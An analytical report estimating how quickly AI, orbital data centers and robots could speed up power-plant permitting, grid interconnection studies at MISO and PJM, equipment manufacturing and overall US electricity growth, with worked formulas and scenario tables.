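Data centers in orbit need no substations, pipelines or construction crews, but they need the same scarce AI chips as data centers on the ground, plus rockets and satellite factories. Adding 10 GW a year, about half the annual growth that Wood Mackenzie forecasts for American data centers, would take about 57,000 Starmind satellites and 2,700 Starship flights, or about seven flights a day. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026. By late November, SpaceX had caught a returning upper stage at the launch tower, but the booster exploded on that flight.

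The same 10 GW would need about 15 GW of light solar arrays that can survive launch and radiation. Factories that make ordinary panels have spare capacity, but the market for space arrays is tiny by comparison, and 10,000 Starlink satellites carry less than 0.3 GW in total. Fuel is a much smaller problem, since the methane burned to launch 1 GW would run a gas-powered site of the same size for about seven weeks.

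Relying on one rocket is also risky, because an accident can stop every launch. After a Vulcan rocket failed on November 15, destroying 40 Amazon satellites, Saxena reported that Vulcan rockets could stay grounded for months. Falcon 9 launches from Florida were also on hold for at least six weeks.

The one real advantage of orbit in a takeoff would be that workers or robots can build almost everything in factories, so faster manufacturing would add computing capacity without a new permit for each site. Robots would also make ground power cheaper, so this advantage would be largest if getting permits and land remained slow.

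### Forecasts

The size of Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and Musk's claim about costs come from Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. Musk's August schedule comes from insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*.

| Who | Date | Forecast | Sells launches? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Early 2026 | Orbit is the cheapest place to train AI within two to three years | Yes |
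| Elon Musk, SpaceX | August 2026 | First launch in late 2027, "significant scale in 2028" | Yes |
| xAI's head of compute | Early 2026 | 1% of the world's computing is in orbit by 2028 | Yes, through SpaceX |
| Jeff Bezos, Blue Origin | No date | Gigawatt-scale sites in space in ten years or more | Yes |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | November 2025 | Launch could cost $200 per kg by about 2035 | No, but Google's parent owns over $82 billion of SpaceX |
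| BCG | 2026 | Feasible at scale in five to ten years, but unlikely to compete on cost | No |
| Forethought | May 2026 | No meaningful share before 2030, possibly most new computing in the 2030s | No |

Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI. Even in its slow scenario, SpaceX launches Starship 1,095 times in 2031 and puts about 4 GW into orbit, but that would still be a small share of the world's AI capacity.

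Meeting the 1% forecast would take 300 MW in orbit if the world's AI capacity stayed at its level at the end of 2025. That is about 1,700 Starmind satellites and 80 Starship flights. If SpaceX launches its first system in late 2027, it would have about a year to launch the rest, and the world's total capacity will be much larger by then.

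## How much AI could speed up the work

Almost every large power project needs permits and grid studies. Much of that work is reading, calculating and writing, which AI systems can increasingly do, but they can't yet cast a turbine blade or pour a foundation. How much time AI saves depends on how a project's schedule divides between desk work and physical work, and on which steps hold up the rest.

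### A four-year gas plant

The steps that are mostly thinking include choosing a site, studying the grid, designing the plant, writing permit applications, buying equipment and scheduling crews. The physical steps include casting blades and winding transformer coils in factories, and pouring concrete, pulling cable and testing the finished plant at the site. Legally required waiting periods also take up part of the schedule. An agency could read an application in a minute and still have to give the public 30 days to comment.

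Suppose a developer builds a combined-cycle gas plant on the site of a retired one, so it needs no new transmission line. The durations below are rough assumptions for a plant that takes four years.

| Step | Months today | Months if the thinking took no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the site and draw up a preliminary design | 4 | 0 |
| Write the permit application | 4 | 0 |
| Agency review and public comment | 10 | 6 |
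| Site work and foundations | 8 | 8 |
| Install the turbines, boilers, pipes and wiring | 16 | 16 |
| Testing and start-up | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 36 |

Detailed design, purchasing and scheduling overlap with the permit review, so doing them faster wouldn't shorten the total time. But better plans could shorten construction by reducing rework. If crews spend a tenth of the 24 months of building on rework, and they halve that, the plant opens about a month earlier.

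The 12-month saving depends on the turbine arriving by the time the foundations are ready. Suppose a developer has a slot reservation, and the turbine arrives 20 months after the preliminary design is finished. Today, it would arrive in month 24, two months before the crews need it. If the thinking took no time, the foundations would be ready in month 14, but the turbine wouldn't arrive until month 20. The plant would then take 42 months, a saving of 6 months instead of 12. A developer without a reservation, facing a four-year wait for a turbine, would cut the total only from 74 months to 70.

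Better decisions could therefore save more time than faster paperwork. A developer who reserved a turbine a year earlier, or chose gas engines because they arrive sooner, could save more time than one who wrote a permit application in one night.

### The formula for a partial speedup

Let p be the share of a project's time that AI affects, and s the factor by which those steps speed up. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

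1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the gas plant, thinking takes 12 of the 48 months, so p is 0.25.

| Share of time affected | Steps go 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Steps take no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

If AI affects steps that take only a quarter of the total time, speeding them up tenfold gets most of the possible gain, and better AI would add little more. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If other work runs in parallel, such as the turbine order, the formula gives an upper limit on the speedup.

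### Grid studies at MISO

The best-documented attempt to automate the analysis is at MISO, which runs the grid in 15 central US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. Its studies depend on power-flow calculations. An engineer enters how much power each plant produces and each customer uses, and the program searches for the voltages at which the power entering every point of the network equals the power leaving it. The equations are nonlinear, so the program starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. Sometimes it never reaches an answer, and the engineer has to find out why. The engineer then repeats the calculation with important lines and plants out of service to see whether the remaining equipment would overload.

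MISO now uses SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies, for the first phase of these studies. SUGAR adds the proposed plants to MISO's planning model, solves it, screens for overloads with a simplified calculation, and checks the results with the full equations. It then chooses grid upgrades by MISO's published rules, divides the cost among developers, and reruns the model to confirm that the upgrades work. Pearl Street Technologies' *Power Flow Model Building with SUGAR* (2022) traces the program's methods to software for designing electronic circuits. SUGAR is therefore closer to conventional simulation than to a language model, but it does the same analytical work that newer AI tools are meant to do.

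In 2024 the company's David Bromberg promised to turn months of work into a single-day study, according to pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024). FERC commissioner David Rosner later wrote that SUGAR had reproduced in 10 days a study that took MISO two years by hand, with largely similar results, Utility Dive reported. Westphal (2025), a manager at MISO, reported in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* that in MISO's own comparison, SUGAR matched more than 99% of the overloads and other problems that MISO's existing software had identified.

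Live studies have taken longer than the rerun. The table uses figures from MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026).

| Year of application | Requests | Capacity | First phase with SUGAR | Agreements due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 778 | 140 GW | 93 business days | Early 2027 |
| 2023 | 351 | 62 GW | 47 business days | Spring 2027 |
| 2025 | 202 | 56 GW | 54 business days | Summer 2027 |

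The 2025 group took longer than the 2023 group despite having far fewer requests, so calculation probably doesn't take up most of the time. Engineers still have to collect data, correct it and review the results with the utilities, and rerunning an old study could skip much of that work.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. The first phase took about two years at its worst, so finishing it in 54 business days, or 76 calendar days, cuts the time by roughly 90%. But the official schedule allows only about 100 days for the first phase, 105 for the second, 60 for the third and 108 to negotiate the agreement, for a total of 373 days. MISO plans to automate the later phases too and expects each to take 54 business days or less. That would shorten the official schedule by about 14%, to about 320 days.

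Real applications take three to four years because late withdrawals force restudies. Quick restudies could therefore save far more than 14%, which is the strongest case for the software.

So far, power plants haven't connected sooner because of it. RTO Insider's *MISO's 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* reported that the 2022 and 2023 groups were behind schedule while MISO worked with the new process, and its *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* reported further delays for those two groups and a third. The capacity of projects that have agreements but aren't built grew from 59 GW in October 2025 to 86 GW in May 2026. MISO's members expect to add a record 14.7 GW in 2026, and at that pace, building the 86 GW would take nearly six years. Faster studies would increase this backlog unless construction speeds up too.

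### PJM, Duke Energy and learned models of the grid

PJM uses AI at an earlier stage. HyperQ, a tool from Google's sister project Tapestry, reads the documents that developers submit, checks for things like proof that they control the land, and flags possible faults for staff, according to Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article Google paid for, claims that HyperQ takes minutes to do work that normally takes weeks, on applications as long as 6,000 pages.

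The first applications under PJM's new rules show that this reading takes up little of the total time. The window closed on April 27, 2026, and 14 weeks later, on August 3, PJM announced that it had accepted 715 of 811 projects. According to a September filing (PJM, 2026), PJM sent the developer of one rejected application a list of faults on June 2, five weeks after the window closed, and then had to allow time for corrections. If HyperQ had eliminated those five weeks, it would have saved 5 to 10% of a process that takes one to two years. PJM plans to measure the tool's effect as this group moves through its studies, and agreements are due in 2028.

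PJM's queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, just before the new projects entered, but AI contributed little to the fall. S&P Global (2026) links it to stricter entry rules and to PJM's refusal of new requests while it worked through the old ones.

The largest time savings that grid operators now propose also come from rule changes. PJM has proposed a one-year review that would take half as long as its current studies, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that the review would replace three full impact studies with a screening round and one full study, and that the first applicants could enter in late November 2027. MISO wants to study a large consumer and its new power plants in parallel, which would take 120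 days instead of the more than 180 that separate studies take.

Utilities are also trying AI agents. Duke Energy's engineers now prepare study data in hours instead of about two weeks, according to its supplier, Amazon Web Services, in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. The median new plant takes five years to go from request to operation, so this saves less than 1% of the time. The saving matters more if engineers are scarce, as Amazon says they are, because each engineer can handle more studies. SUGAR could also study data centers' requests, but in April 2025 Pearl Street wasn't working with any utility on this, according to ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers.

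A newer approach is to train a neural network on many solved cases so that it can predict a solution without working through the equations. Google DeepMind's CANOS, described in 2024, predicts how much each plant should generate to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. On test grids with up to 10,000 connection points, it came within 1% of the lowest cost in well under a tenth of a second. That speed would let planners test thousands of combinations of upgrades and withdrawals. But connection studies look for rare conditions in which a line overloads, and a neural network's predictions tend to be least reliable in conditions unlike its training cases. Engineers would therefore still have to confirm the results with a conventional program. ERCOT and MIT are also working on machine learning for connection planning, as Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*.

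### Designing turbines, transformers and alloys

Turbine designers simulate the flow of gas and heat around many possible blade shapes. A neural network trained on earlier simulations can almost instantly estimate how a new shape will perform, so engineers need to run full simulations of only the most promising ones. Better blades raise the output of each turbine, which helps when factories can't make more turbines. If a redesign added 3% to the output of every machine, the total capacity of the turbines GE Vernova plans to make in 2028 would rise by about 0.7 GW.

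A completely new turbine would not add to supply for years. Doosan Enerbility took ten years to bring its first large model into commercial operation. Even if design took half of that time and AI eliminated it, a company starting today would still finish after 2030, and much of the remaining time would go to testing. The turbines that buyers are waiting for now are existing models, which are already designed.

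Finding better alloys faster runs into the same problem. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736. But a blade alloy has to do much more than stay stable. It has to resist creep for years, and engineers can only partly shorten the test by heating the metal further. They use the Larson-Miller rule, which says that for a given load the quantity

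T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

stays the same, where T is the temperature in kelvin and t the hours until the sample breaks. An alloy that lasts 25,000 hours at 950°C should therefore break after about 2,750 hours at 1,000°C. This cuts nearly three years to under four months. Hotter still would be quicker, but then the metal may fail in a way that it never would in service. AI could reduce the number of alloys that need testing, but someone still has to run the last test.

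Engineering is a small part of the wait for transformers. In the earlier example of a 143-week lead time, engineering and approval take 20 weeks, so removing them would speed up delivery by a factor of 1.16. The queue would remain, because the winding halls and test bays could handle no more transformers than before. AI could help more by making it practical to redesign equipment to avoid scarce parts, as when solid-state transformers replace the pad-mounted transformers in a data center.

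### More good parts from the same factory

Improving factory yield, the share of parts that pass inspection, would raise output without new machines. Foundries rarely publish their yields for large turbine blades. Software could learn from temperature readings and X-rays which furnace settings cause defects. If this raised yield from 60% to 80%, for example, the same furnaces would produce a third more good blades. GE Vernova plans to raise output by less, 20%, between 2026 and 2028. The turbine maker would still have to approve the new process, and extra blades would help only if casting is the slowest step.

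Mitsubishi expects a 30% gain from reorganizing its Takasago plant, which suggests that improvements of this size are possible. AI could do much of the analysis behind such changes in other factories, but there is little public evidence yet that it has raised output in a turbine foundry or transformer plant.

### A caution from software

Software developers were among the first to adopt AI, and their output shows how gains at one step can shrink by the time the work is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before most people used such tools.

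| Measure | Change after adopting all three generations of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI didn't speed up, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, output is

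Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI's contribution and H the human one, both starting at 1. Tripling X raises Y by 24%, and making X unlimited raises it by 26%.

Software isn't a perfect guide to power projects, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields. Demand for new apps was also weak, as their number rose but their total use didn't, whereas power developers have buyers waiting. But a software company can speed up reviews within weeks by hiring or by trusting the AI more, while a turbine maker short of castings needs more furnaces, which take longer to add. The gains lost between the first step and the last could easily be as large in power as in software.

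### Three cases

The rough estimates below show how fast the United States could add electricity supply if AI helped in three different ways, listed in order of how much AI would have to improve. They count the average output of new plants, using the 18 GW planned for 2026, or about 3.5% of American generation.

| | Average output added each year | Share of today's generation | Step that binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
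| Planned for 2026 | 18 GW | 3.5% | |
| AI as an engineering tool | 20–23 GW | About 4% | Output of existing factories |
| AI directing human workers | 32–45 GW | 6–8% | Starting new production lines |
| Robots doing the work | 80–125 GW | 15–23% | Time to build each new generation of factories |

**AI as an engineering tool.** Finishing every project sooner raises the number finished each year only temporarily. If plants took six months less from start to finish, the country would get half a year's additions early, about 9 GW, then return to the old rate. A lasting increase requires factories and crews to produce more, and the estimate assumes that better yields and scheduling add 10 to 30%. The supply of large transformers limits nearly every kind of plant that connects to the grid, and the supply of blade castings limits gas plants. Faster studies alone won't get plants built. In MISO,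 47% of the unbuilt capacity that already has interconnection agreements is solar, even though panels are plentiful.

Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise output tenfold, a figure it gets by multiplying three guesses. Workers who wear cameras and get constant advice from AI might produce twice as much, since the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run companies might produce three times as much, which is the gap between top and average firms. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the number of people doing manual work. Davidson and Hadshar call their Forethought paper a rough note. The threefold guess is the weakest, because top firms also have better machines.

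Better advice to operators doesn't make furnaces or drying chambers run faster. If people's work determines two thirds of the time it takes to make and install power equipment, and AI direction speeds up that part tenfold, the formula gives a 2.5-fold gain. A threefold speedup gives a 1.8-fold gain. These gains produce the table's 32 to 45 GW. Going further requires new casting lines and test bays, which now take two to three years to start, so most of the increase would arrive about three years after companies began. Licensing would also hold back former office workers in electrical jobs.

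The generating capacity China added in 2025, using human workers, could raise its generation by about 10%. The United States would have to come close to that rate without China's experienced factories, so 6 to 8% is ambitious but not absurd.

If robots do the work, Binder's model gives 4.3 to 6.7 years for the first doubling of energy output, with construction delays of half a year to a year and 30 to 50% of GDP going into investment. Doubling American supply over that period means adding 80 to 125 GW of average output per year if spread evenly, but the additions would start far below that and end well above it.

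Forethought estimates a similar pace for robots in two ways. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. The second estimate assumes a $100,000 robot that works around the clock at twice an average worker's productivity. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But at that pace companies would have to build new factories in weeks, which now takes one to two years. Allowing for that, Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of roughly a year, though elsewhere in the paper they write "a few years".

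These figures describe how quickly robots could multiply once they can do every job. Power plants would multiply more slowly, as they do in Binder's model. A turbine factory also has to exist before its turbines can run a power plant, and those steps can't overlap completely. Later rounds of construction would take less time because of experience. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after one to five doublings in their number. If so, construction would be much faster in the last year of the first energy doubling than at its start, unless companies still ran each new turbine design for 8,000 hours before selling it.
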